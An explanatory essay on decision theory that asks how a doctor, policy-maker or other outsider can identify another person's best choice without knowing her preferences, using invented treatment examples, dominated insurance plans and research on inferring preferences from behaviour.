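# Identifying the best decision for another person without knowing their preferences

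## What makes a decision best for a person, and what it takes to identify it

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what their choices will lead to. Its standard advice is to take the option with the highest expected utility, which weights how much the person wants each possible result by how likely it is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an option's value means its value according to the person facing the choice.

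However, many decisions are made on someone else's behalf. Doctors recommend treatments, relatives decide for a parent who can no longer speak, officials set the options open to thousands of strangers, and AI systems pick things for their users. Anyone who chooses for another person is an outsider. If the best decision for a person depends on what she wants, an outsider who does not know what she wants may be unable to identify that decision, however much else he knows. In simple cases, one can work out exactly how far this difficulty extends.

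### From preferences to expected utility

An option is something a person can do, such as having an operation or leaving an umbrella at home. An outcome is a way things may turn out, including everything about it that matters to that person. Each option gives each outcome some probability. Her preferences are her ranking of the outcomes, including how much of one good she would give up for another. They need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that someone can prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners.

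Knowing how a person ranks the outcomes is not enough to identify her best decision. The same entry gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She would most like to stay dry without carrying an umbrella, next to stay dry carrying one, and least to get wet. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 to her. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Now suppose the outcomes are worth 8, 4 and 2, which keeps their order but changes the gaps between them. Taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

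These numbers are utilities, and an option's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Theorists find utilities using lotteries, a method the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. For example, a traveller might like a holiday in Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Theorists would assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities. If she is indifferent when the lottery carries a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is a convention, like the zero on a thermometer, and any other starting point and unit would rank the options the same way. Because each person's scale is set by convention, utilities cannot be compared across people.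 Two travellers can both put Bangkok at 3/4 even if one longs for these trips and the other hardly cares. An outsider looking for the best option for one person does not need that comparison, because he only has to compare her options with each other.

Early decision theory valued gambles by the same rule for everyone. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, starts the history with Blaise Pascal, who valued a gamble at the average amount of money it would pay. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with its utility, which he calculated for everyone as the logarithm of total wealth. If he had been right, and if money were all that mattered, anyone who knew the odds and a person's wealth could have worked out her best gamble without asking her anything. Later theorists let each person have her own utility function, over outcomes of any kind, so knowing the odds and her wealth was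 no longer enough. Buchak doubts that people can identify their exact utilities by introspection, but von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's choices between pairs of lotteries determine the whole function, provided that her preferences obey certain axioms of consistency.

### Surgery or surveillance

Take an invented patient with a cancer that may or may not spread. He can have surgery now, or he can choose surveillance, which means regular check-ups and treatment only if the disease advances. The best available evidence gives these probabilities:

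| | Dies | Lives with a lasting side effect | Lives without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| Surveillance | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Assume that nothing else about the two options matters to him. Set the utility of death at 0, of healthy life at 1, and of life with the side effect at 1 − d. The letter d stands for what the side effect takes away. A patient with d = 0 would not mind it at all, and a patient with d = 1 would find it as bad as death. In terms of lotteries, d is the highest risk of death he would run to be rid of it. The expected utilities are then:

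Surgery: 0.05 × 0 + 0.40 × (1 − d) + 0.55 × 1 = 0.95 − 0.40d

Surveillance: 0.10 × 0 + 0.10 × (1 − d) + 0.80 × 1 = 0.90 − 0.10d

Compared with surveillance, surgery lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points and raises the risk of the side effect by 30. If d is how bad the side effect is for a person as a fraction of how bad dying is, the net benefit of surgery is 0.05 − 0.30d. Surgery is therefore better only for someone to whom the side effect is less than 1/6 as bad as dying.

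For a patient with d = 0.05, surgery is worth 0.93 and surveillance 0.895, so he should have surgery. For a patient with d = 0.40, the values are 0.79 and 0.86, so he should choose surveillance. Both men would rather be healthy than live with the side effect, and would rather live with it than die. A doctor who knew only these preferences would have no reason to advise them differently, but the same advice would be wrong for one of them.

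Real people differ in this way too. Quinlan, O'Brien and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying patient preferences for symptomatic breast clinic referral*, interviewed 35 women in Dublin who had no symptoms of breast cancer. Each woman considered 11 states of health that might follow a breast complaint and gave the risk of death she would accept to avoid each one, which is how d is defined above. The researchers combined each woman's utilities with a single set of medical probabilities. Watchful waiting came out best for 25 women and immediate referral to a breast clinic for the other 10. The sample was small and nearly all university-educated, and women with an actual lump might answer differently, so the proportions can't be generalized to all patients. But the split itself must come from differences in the women's utilities, because the probabilities were the same for everyone.

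Medical Xpress' *Active surveillance for low-risk prostate cancer may offer better quality-of-life* (2010) reports a decision analysis in which surveillance gave men with low-risk prostate cancer more quality-adjusted years of life than immediate treatment did. The researchers still would not recommend surveillance to everyone. The best strategy depended on how much weight a man put on particular states of health, so they concluded that the decision had to be individual.

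### A best decision that the doctor cannot name

Each of the two invented patients has a best decision, determined by his d and the medical probabilities, whether or not anyone has calculated it. A doctor who knows every available medical fact but not d can write down both formulas and derive the threshold of 1/6, but she still cannot tell which option is best for her patient. Identifying the best decision means having only one candidate left, given the evidence and the stated assumptions, and she has two. Better studies of the operation might move the threshold a little, but they would not show whether his d is above or below it.

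Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn applied this point to medicine in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012): "an accurate medical diagnosis is no longer sufficient to identify the proper treatment." A doctor also needs a "preference diagnosis", an inference about what the patient would choose if fully informed. They describe two women who have surgery for breast cancer. Linda never had cancer, because someone mixed up the biopsy results, and the hospital opens an inquiry at once. Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure, did have cancer. Afterwards she talks to a friend who chose hormone therapy instead because she expected to die of something else first, and Susan bitterly regrets her mastectomy. Nobody investigates, because her medical record shows no error. The example mixes two problems: Susan's doctor didn't know her preferences, and Susan herself lacked facts, as she seems not to have considered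 hormone therapy properly until her friend brought it up.

The doctor in the invented case only needs to know whether her patient's d is above or below 1/6, not everything he wants. If she can establish only that it is between 0.2 and 0.9, surveillance is certainly best for him, even though she knows very little about how he feels. Narrowing it down to between 0.16 and 0.18 would not identify the best option, because that range includes 1/6, though by then it hardly matters which he gets. She could find out which side he is on by asking whether he would run a one-in-six risk of death to be rid of the side effect, if he could answer reliably. With eleven states of health, as in the Dublin interviews, the boundary between the options depends on eleven numbers instead of one, but the doctor still only has to know which side of it the patient is on.

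### Ignorance of facts and ignorance of preferences

An outsider often knows the probabilities better than the person facing the decision. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn report that in one American study, nearly 90% of patients with stable coronary artery disease believed that a procedure to open the heart's arteries would lower their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence that it would not. A cardiologist can correct that belief without changing the patient's preferences.

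The correction can reverse what a patient asks for. Suppose the man with d = 0.40 has heard that surgery causes the side effect in only 10% of cases and leaves 85% of patients healthy. On those figures surgery is worth 0.91 to him and surveillance 0.86, so he requests the operation. The real figure is 40%, and surveillance is best for him. He reasoned correctly from a false number, so a doctor who took his request as evidence that he did not much mind the side effect would have misread him. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn also cite a finding that once men with benign prostate disease learned about the risk of sexual dysfunction after surgery, 40% fewer of them preferred to have it. They had most likely underestimated the risk, as in the example, although we cannot rule out from the figure alone that thinking about it also changed how much they minded.

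People usually know their own preferences better than someone deciding for them does, and medical training does not remove that advantage. According to the same account, doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation*, a paper on differences in medical practice, describes how such misjudgements affected prostate surgery in the United States. In the early 1980s the number of operations varied widely from region to region, as did local urologists' theories of benefit and harm. The best choice was the one that maximised the individual patient's utility, but most decisions rested on an average utility that the urologist assigned. Even an accurate average can mislead. The two invented patients have d = 0.05 and d = 0.40, which gives a mean of 0.225. Because this is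 above the threshold of 1/6, a doctor who applied the mean to both would send both to surveillance, and the man with d = 0.05 would miss the operation he should have had.

Some of the relevant facts are also unknown to everyone. Quinlan and colleagues found no published estimate of how often doctors diagnose cancer in women who return after a period of watchful waiting, so they used a clinical guess of 10%. When they raised it to 18%, the number of women for whom waiting was best fell from 25 to 10, even though every utility stayed the same. So "best" has to mean best on the available evidence. A man with d = 0.05 who chooses surgery and dies during the operation was unlucky, but he still made the best decision available to him.

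### When no single option is best

All of this assumes that the patient has an exact d, and he may not. Decision theorists call a person's preferences complete when, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers deny that rationality requires complete preferences. A patient might be sure that he would accept a 10% risk of death to escape the side effect and sure that he would not accept 25%, but have no settled view about the risks in between. Surgery is better for him at d = 0.10 (0.91 to 0.89), while surveillance is better at d = 0.25 (0.875 to 0.85).

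He is not simply indifferent, and a small improvement to one option can show this. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) calls this test "sweetening". Suppose the risk of death in surgery falls from 5% to 4%, and the extra point goes to healthy survival. An indifferent patient would now choose surgery. The patient with the gap in his preferences remains torn, because the improvement only moves the threshold from 1/6 to 1/5, which is still within his range. Theorists represent such a person by a set of utility functions. Under one rule they have proposed, he may take any option that is best according to at least one function in the set. Here that allows both options, so even if the doctor knew his preferences perfectly, there would be no single best decision for her to find.

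Some philosophers hold that the gap is only apparent, and that one option is always better or the two are exactly equal, even if no one can tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* allows that reflection might fill a gap in exactly one way, in any of several ways, or not at all. The doctor may be unable to tell these cases apart, or to distinguish them from that of a patient who knows what he prefers but hasn't mentioned it.

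Even an exact d might not be enough to identify the best decision. On Buchak's rival theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may rationally differ in how much risk of something bad they will accept for a chance of something good, even if they attach the same utilities to outcomes. If she is right, an outsider would also need to know the person's attitude to risk.

He also has to decide which preferences he is looking for. A person's actual preferences are those she has now. Her informed preferences are those she would have after thinking carefully, in a calm mood and with all the relevant information, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there is no easy way to work out what they would be. Her welfare preferences are the ranking that measures her own good. Her behaviour may not follow that ranking, either because she makes a mistake or because, as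 the economist Amartya Sen argued, people also act on commitments to traditions and moral principles. (Some philosophers measure a person's good by something other than preference.) These rankings can put the same patient on different sides of the threshold. A man might have a d of 0.40 today because he dreads a side effect he has only read about, but a d of 0.05 after a month of talking to people who live with it. Surveillance is then the best choice by his current preferences, even though surgery would be best by the ones he would have after that month.

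## What outsiders can establish without knowing the preferences

A doctor who does not know how much her patient minds the side effect can still rule some treatments out. Suppose a drug becomes available for the same cancer. Of the patients who take it, 10% die, 20% live with the side effect and 70% live without it, so the drug is worth 0.90 − 0.20d. Surveillance is worth 0.90 − 0.10d, which is more for anyone who minds the side effect. A man who doesn't mind it (d = 0) gets the same value from both, but surgery is worth more to him, at 0.95. The drug is therefore not the best choice for any patient.

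### Striking out dominated options

An outsider can list every preference the person might have and compare two options under each one. If the first option is at least as good under every preference and better under at least one, it dominates the second, and the outsider can rule the second out. Repeating this for the other pairs leaves only the undominated options.

For the invented patient, the list of possible preferences is every value of d from 0 to 1. Suppose the hospital also offers radiotherapy, after which 8% of patients die, 30% live with the side effect and 62% live without it. Radiotherapy is then worth 0.92 − 0.30d, and the four treatments compare as follows:

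| | d = 0 | d = 0.05 | d = 0.20 | d = 0.40 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Surveillance | 0.90 | 0.895 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Drug | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Radiotherapy | 0.92 | 0.905 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Surveillance dominates the drug. Surgery and surveillance both remain, because each is better on one side of the 1/6 threshold.

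Radiotherapy is harder to rule out. It is better than surveillance for patients with d below 0.1 and better than surgery for patients with d above 0.3, so neither dominates it. But it is never the best treatment, because every patient would do better with one or the other. An outsider who only compared treatments in pairs would miss this, but could find it by adding a hypothetical option in which the patient tosses a fair coin and has surgery on heads and surveillance on tails. The coin toss is worth 0.925 − 0.25d, which is more than radiotherapy for every value of d, so the doctor can drop radiotherapy from the list.

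Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, prove that under certain assumptions every undominated choice is the best one in some situation. If the situations are the preferences a person might have, an outsider who has ruled out every dominated option can't safely rule out any others without learning more about the person.

### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

Some comparisons don't require probabilities. A state of the world is one way that things outside a person's control may turn out, such as how ill she will be next year. One option dominates another state by state if its result is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.

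An employee might have to choose between two health insurance plans that cover the same care. Each has a deductible, which is the amount she pays for her own care each year before the insurer pays the rest. Plan A costs $1,800 a year and has a $500 deductible, while Plan B costs $1,200 and has a $1,000 deductible. If she needs no care, she spends $1,800 under Plan A and $1,200 under Plan B. If her medical bills come to $1,000 or more, she spends $2,300 under Plan A and $2,200 under Plan B. Plan B is at least $100 cheaper whatever her medical bills are, so an outsider can recommend it without knowing how ill she expects to be or how she feels about risk. He only has to assume that she would rather have more money than less.

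Many real employees choose plans like Plan A. In *Choose to Lose* (2017), the economists Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor studied 23,894 employees of an American firm who chose from a large menu of health plans. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how they split the cost of care between employee and insurer. Because of how the firm set prices, an otherwise identical plan with a high deductible dominated nearly every plan with a lower one. Most employees chose a dominated plan, and their excess spending came to 24% of their premiums. Low-income employees were more likely to choose one, and most employees did not switch to a cheaper plan the following year.

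Menus like this are common. In *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor (2022) analysed the plans that American firms offer. When a firm offered both a high-deductible and a lower-deductible plan, the most an employee could spend was lower under the high-deductible plan 62% of the time. They estimate that the high-deductible plan dominated the other at roughly half of these firms. One likely cause is that people who expect large medical bills tend to pick the lower deductible, which raises the premium for everyone on that plan. Liu, Liu and colleagues cite studies published between 2011 and 2025 as evidence that consumers often choose unsuitable or even dominated plans.

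### Did the employees have a good reason?

Dominance holds only if the outsider has listed everything that matters to the person. If Plan A also covered a hospital that the employee wanted to use, she might sensibly pay more for it. The plans that Bhargava and his co-authors studied differed only in costs, but the timing of those costs might still matter. An employer usually takes premiums out of each pay packet, whereas a $1,000 deductible can fall due all at once in January. Someone with no savings might put off treatment under Plan B that she would have had under Plan A. This could help explain why low-income employees chose dominated plans more often.

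The same researchers asked people to make hypothetical choices between plans to test several explanations for why employees chose dominated plans. They concluded that the main reason was poor understanding of health insurance, not an informed wish to avoid high deductibles. These experiments are weaker evidence than real purchases would be, because mistakes in hypothetical choices don't cost people money. They also can't show that every employee who chose a dominated plan was mistaken, since a few may have had a good reason.

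Employees may also choose dominated plans to avoid the effort of comparing dozens of plans. But in the experiments, the size and complexity of the menu did not explain most of the dominated choices, which suggests that effort is not the main cause. Even if effort did explain an employee's choice, the dominated plan would be no better for her. An outsider who has already compared the plans can tell her which one is cheaper, saving her both money and effort.

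A choice can cost someone money without being dominated. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) uses records and a survey from a large public university to study both employees who take dominated health plans and employees who forgo employer contributions to their retirement savings. Forgoing a contribution leaves an employee with less money overall. However, people usually can't spend retirement savings until much later, so an employee who badly needs cash this month may have a good reason to keep her whole salary. To call her choice a mistake, an outsider would have to know something about how she weighs money now against money later.

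An omission of this kind could also make the doctor wrong about the drug. Suppose her patient finds regular check-ups so worrying that they reduce the value of surveillance by 0.03, to 0.87 − 0.10d. The drug is then the best of the four treatments if his d is between 0.25 and 0.30. At d = 0.28, for example, the drug is worth 0.844, compared with 0.842 for surveillance and 0.838 for surgery. The doctor's original comparison was correct assuming that only death and the side effect mattered to him, but the worry of check-ups matters to him too.

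### Comparing chances instead of states

Even on the original assumption, surveillance does not dominate the drug state by state, because a particular man might have a tumour that the drug would destroy but check-ups would catch too late. The doctor can only compare the chances of each result. If 100 typical patients on each treatment were lined up from the best result to the worst, the first 80 under surveillance would be healthy, the next 10 would have the side effect and the last 10 would die. On the drug, the first 70 would be healthy, the next 20 would have the side effect and the last 10 would die. At every place in the line, the result under surveillance is at least as good as the result on the drug, and it is better at places 71 to 80.

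This is first-order stochastic dominance. For every outcome, the dominant option gives at least as high a chance of a result that good or better, and for at least one outcome it gives a higher chance. The doctor only has to assume that her patient prefers healthy life to life with the side effect, and either to death. When the outcomes are amounts of money or years of life, the only assumption needed is that more is better.

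Christian Tarsney, in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), argues for rejecting options that fail this test. Most people agree that it is irrational to choose an option that another option dominates state by state. If all that matters about an option is how likely it makes each outcome, it makes no difference which states lead to which outcomes. One can therefore rearrange the outcomes across states, as in the line of patients, until the dominating option is at least as good in every state and better in some, and the agreed rule applies. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that permits a person to choose a stochastically dominated option. Even Buchak's theory, which allows people to differ in their attitudes to risk, rules this out, so the doctor can reject the drug without knowing her patient's attitude.

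She can't use the same test to choose between surgery and surveillance, because surgery gives him a better chance of surviving (95% versus 90%) while surveillance gives him a better chance of surviving without the side effect (80% versus 55%).

### Stronger assumptions leave fewer options

An outsider who assumes more about a person can rule out more options. Suppose one treatment gives a patient an equal chance of living 6 or 12 more years, while another gives her an equal chance of 3 or 14. Neither has first-order dominance, because the first has the better worst case and the second has the better best case. But if the patient dislikes risk, the first treatment is better for her, because it gives her more years on average (9 instead of 8.5) and its outcome varies less.

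Second-order stochastic dominance is the general version of this test. One option dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high for everyone who prefers more to less and dislikes risk, and higher for some of them. Disliking risk here means that each extra year adds less utility than the one before. The outsider can check that the dominant option's average is never lower across the worst tenth of each option's results, the worst fifth and so on, up to all of them. In the example, the averages are 6 and 3 years for the worst half of results, and 9 and 8.5 years for all of them.

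*Stochastic Dominance and Medical Decision Making* (Leshno and Levy, 2004) shows how doctors could use this method when they lack full information about patients' preferences. Its example is a small swelling in the aorta, the main blood vessel from the heart. By assuming that patients dislike risk, Leshno and Levy can divide the possible treatments into an inferior set and an efficient set, and patients should always choose from the efficient set. They also describe a version of the method for people with S-shaped utility functions, who avoid risk when they stand to gain but seek it when they stand to lose.

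Assumptions about people's preferences can be wrong for a particular person. A woman who badly wants to see her granddaughter graduate in 13 years might reasonably prefer the riskier treatment, since it gives her a 50% chance of being there and the safer one gives her none. If her doctor assumed that she disliked risk, he would rule out the best option for her.

Assuming so little about preferences can prevent an outsider from ranking two options that almost everyone would rank the same way. Suppose the choice is between $1,000 for certain and a gamble with a 99% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of $990. Almost everyone would take the gamble, but it doesn't dominate the sure payment under either test because its worst result is $10 lower. Someone who desperately needed $1,000 tomorrow and had almost no use for more would choose the sure payment. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by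 "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, proposed "almost stochastic dominance", which excludes extreme utility functions from the comparison. An outsider who uses it assumes that the person they are choosing for doesn't have one of the excluded functions.

### Why hard decisions leave several options

Doctors rarely offer a treatment that is worse than another in every respect, so choices between treatments tend to involve trade-offs. *Information provision and decision-making in the treatment of abdominal aortic aneurysm* lists surgery, surveillance and conservative treatment as options for the swelling in the aorta that Leshno and Levy used as their example. The choice depends partly on the patient's medical condition and partly on how he weighs the alternatives.

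People with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, face a similar choice between several kinds of surgery and continued medication, and *Beyond the Average* models how they make it. Patients generally wanted a better quality of life and better bowel control, and wanted to avoid complications and a permanent stoma (an opening in the abdomen for waste). If one operation had been better on all of these counts, a surgeon could have ruled out the others. But patients differed widely in how much weight they gave to almost every feature, and some strongly preferred medication while others did not. The estimate of their average preference also depended on the model. Patients appeared to lean towards medication when the model gave them all the same preferences, but away from it on average when preferences could vary.

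At the other extreme, if everyone shares the same preferences and a policy-maker knows what they are, she can simply work out the best option and assign it to everyone, however badly they would have chosen for themselves (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023, *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*). The paper defines preferences over the options themselves, so sharing the same preferences also requires the facts to favour the same option for everyone. Two patients with the same d might need different treatments if one had a more dangerous tumour.

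A single assignment can be best for every patient even if their preferences differ. If the policy-maker knew that every patient's d was above 1/6, and they all faced the same medical risks, surveillance would be best for all of them.

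## What a person's choices reveal about their preferences

To do more than rule options out, an outsider has to learn something about the person, and can start with the person's past choices. Suppose another hospital offered the invented patient surgery or surveillance last month, with the same risks as before, and he chose surgery. If he knew the risks and made no mistake, his d is at most 1/6, because with a higher d surveillance would have been better for him.

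Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, an approach Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s. A choice shows only that an option was at least as good for the person as the others on offer. The patient may dread surgery but dread surveillance more. Or his d may be exactly 1/6, which would make him indifferent between the two.

More choices narrow the range of possible values of d. Suppose he would still have surgery if it lowered his risk of death by 3 percentage points instead of 5, but would refuse it if it lowered the risk by only 2. The net benefit of surgery is zero at d = 1/10 when the reduction is 3 points and at d = 1/15 when it is 2 points, so his d lies between 1/15 and 1/10. The doctor can now predict how he would choose between many other pairs of treatments, including some he has never heard of.

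Before inferring a person's preferences from her choices, an outsider can check whether those choices fit any preferences at all. Suppose a shopper buys basket A in a week when basket B would have cost less, and buys basket B the next week, when A would have cost less. If she would always rather have more than less, no fixed ranking explains both purchases. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite list of purchases contains no contradiction of this kind, either between two baskets or around a longer cycle, then some utility function fits it. Usually many do. A shopper who passes this test may still make mistakes. For example, she may consistently buy white bread because she wrongly believes it is more nourishing than brown.

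The doctor also assumes that the treatment a man would choose for himself is the best one for her to choose for him. His choices can't confirm this. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate the problem with an absurd case in which a person would be happiest if a painful death were her only option, but prefers cake to death whenever she has a choice. She always takes the cake, so her choices could never reveal that imposing death on her would be best. Nobody believes such a person exists, but that belief comes from common sense rather than from anyone's choices.

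In one of their more realistic examples, a woman always shares with others when she can. She may enjoy sharing, or she may share only because she would feel guilty otherwise, and would be happier if the occasion never arose. An outsider who watched her give money away every week would see the same behavior in both cases.

### Two reasons to buy the same insurance

A false belief can be mistaken for a preference, as with the patient who asked for surgery after hearing the wrong figure for its side effect. Even repeated choices may not show whether a person is acting on a false belief or a preference.

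Suppose a policy costs $60 a year and pays $1,000 if thieves take the owner's bicycle. Thieves take 2% of such bicycles each year, so the average payout is $20. Two buyers each value the policy at $80, but for different reasons. The first is cautious. She knows that the risk is 2%, but losing $1,000 all at once would be four times as bad for her as spending it a little at a time, so the policy is worth 0.02 × 4 × $1,000 = $80 to her. The second is misinformed. Losing $1,000 all at once would be no worse for her than spending it gradually, but she believes that the risk is 8%, so she values the policy at 0.08 × $1,000 = $80.

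Both women buy the policy and would stop if the price rose above $80. An insurer could never tell them apart by changing the price, because the most each woman will pay depends only on how likely she thinks the loss is multiplied by how much she dislikes it. Yet the policy is the best choice for the cautious buyer and a waste for the misinformed one, who pays $60 for something worth $20 to her. An outsider who renewed both policies because the women had always bought them would repeat the misinformed buyer's error, while one who cancelled both because the average payout is only $20 would harm the cautious buyer.

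The outsider could use a bet to tell the cautious buyer from the misinformed one. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes how to measure beliefs this way. Each woman could choose between a bet that pays $10 if thieves take a particular stranger's bicycle this year and a lottery ticket with a 5% chance of paying $10. The cautious buyer would take the ticket because she thinks the theft has only a 2% chance, while the misinformed buyer would bet on the theft because she thinks it has an 8% chance. This assumes that both women want the better chance of winning $10 and don't care what happens to the stranger's bicycle. A bet on a woman's own bicycle would be less reliable, since $10 might matter more to her just after a theft.

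### Any preferences can fit any behaviour

Both buyers choose what they believe is best for them, but a man who smokes every day while wishing he could stop does not seem to. To infer what he wants from what he does, an outsider needs to know his decision procedure, which is the process, mistakes included, that turns a person's preferences into behaviour.

The outsider can't see the decision procedure either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't separate a person's preferences from their decision procedure using behaviour alone, even if he knows what the person would do in every possible situation. For any behaviour and any preferences, some decision procedure turns those preferences into that behaviour, because there is always a procedure that produces the behaviour whatever the preferences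 are. The paper is about AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies to any observer.

A woman who always chooses tea over coffee may like tea better and choose what she likes best. She may instead like coffee better and always choose what she likes least. Or she may take tea out of habit, whichever she likes better. All three explanations predict the same choices between tea and coffee, so watching her for longer can't distinguish them. Offering her other drinks doesn't help either, because an observer can extend each explanation to cover whatever she does next. The difference matters to a host who has to pour her a drink without asking. He should pour tea if she chooses what she likes best and coffee if she chooses what she likes least. If she chooses out of habit, he can't tell from her choices which to pour.

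Guessing wrong can cause a lot of regret, which is the utility a person loses by getting one option instead of the best one. Suppose the drink she likes is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1. If the host always pours tea and she likes coffee, her regret is 2 each time, the maximum possible. If he tosses a coin, her expected utility is 0 whichever drink she likes, so her expected regret is 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever an ignorant observer does on a person's behalf, she might have preferences under which her regret is at least half the maximum possible.

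They compare their result to David Hume's argument that no one can work out what ought to be purely from what is. Similarly, working out what would be good for a person from what she does requires an assumption that connects the two.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Most people would dismiss the idea that the tea drinker loves coffee and keeps choosing what she likes least, because it seems needlessly complicated. Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the evidence equally well, a rule known as Occam's razor. If the rule worked here, the outsider could ignore the strange explanations and keep the sensible one.

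To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. An explanation consists of preferences and a decision procedure. Applying the procedure to the preferences produces the behaviour and takes very little extra code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.

But the crude explanations are barely longer than a description of what the woman does. A programmer can write down the creature of habit by taking that description and adding an instruction to ignore her preferences. He can write down a perfect maximiser by adding a rule that gives one point to whatever she does and none to anything else, and an instruction to pick the action with the most points. If he reverses both the points and the instruction, he gets the woman who always does what she likes least.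 The same tricks work for any behaviour, so these are always among the shortest explanations.

A realistic explanation of the woman's choices is probably longer. She may like tea but forget that it keeps her awake, drink more of it when she is bored, and pay too much for a brand because she saw it next to an expensive one. A program that describes her has to include the strength of each tendency. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full explanation would need a separate number for each.

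They argue for this last step but do not prove it. Their main evidence is that people disagree about which behaviour is rational. Judgements vary between cultures and within them, and a person may even assess her own values differently when the questions come in a different order. If a short calculation could extract the sensible explanation from a person's behaviour, we might expect people to agree on that explanation more often, and someone to have found the calculation by now. This evidence is suggestive, but there could still be a short method that no one has thought of yet.

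Another of their results doesn't depend on this conjecture. If we reverse every preference in the most sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, and make the procedure aim for the worst outcome instead of the best, the two changes cancel out. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

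However, a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct explanation of the tea drinker and every other explanation takes millions of characters. The simplest explanation in that language would be the correct one. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed length to any program, but there is no limit to how large that length can be for some pairs of languages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a short program can find a maximum or reverse a sign. They acknowledge that no one has settled what makes a language reasonable.

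This gap in the argument is real, but it doesn't help an outsider much. He could design the language with the convenient "0" only if he already knew what the woman wants. A less extreme language might have short words for habit, temptation and forgetfulness, which would make realistic explanations shorter relative to crude ones. But by choosing those words, he would be deciding in advance which mistakes people are likely to make.

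Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting the computer's running time as well as the program's length doesn't rule out the crude explanations. An outsider could insist that the preferences and the procedure be about equally complex. This excludes the three simplest cases, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that others could replace them, such as one that treats the woman as acting out of habit in half of her decisions and as a perfect maximiser in the other half.

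### Assumptions about mistakes

People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about how preferences lead to behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and isn't enjoying it. An observer without such assumptions, obvious as they seem, could not learn them just by watching more people shout.

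An outsider doesn't need a complete list. The doctor, for example, only needs assumptions strong enough to rule out the decision procedures that would put her patient's d on the other side of 1/6.

Some assumptions come from finding a situation where the person's preferences are obvious. Kőszegi and Rabin start with a woman who has just seen a fair coin land heads six times. If she bets on heads and is right, she wins $1 with probability 0.55. If she bets on tails and is right, she wins it with probability 0.45. Heads therefore gives her a 27.5% chance of the dollar and tails a 22.5% chance, but she bets on tails. Either she enjoys betting on a change so much that she will accept a smaller chance of the dollar, or she believes that tails is "due", a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. The mistake is much more plausible, and it also predicts what she will do in other situations.

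Once the outsider knows about the mistake, he can learn from choices that would otherwise make no sense. In Kőszegi and Rabin's other paper, a woman who has just seen three heads would rather have 4 apples if the next flip is heads and 4 oranges if it is tails than 5 oranges for heads and 5 apples for tails. After three tails, she accepts four pieces of fruit instead of five to get the oranges on heads. When she has seen no flips, she takes the gambles with more fruit. She keeps putting the oranges on the side she thinks is due, so she must like oranges more than apples. An outsider who assumed she makes no mistakes would have to conclude that her taste in fruit depends on the previous flips.

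This method works best when the outsider can compare beliefs with known probabilities. People's mistakes about their own future wishes are harder to establish, though choices can reveal some of them. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts priced a dose of a heroin substitute that they would receive at a fixed future time. Addicts who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were going without. Both groups were pricing the same future dose, so it is hard to see how both could have been right about how much they would want it.

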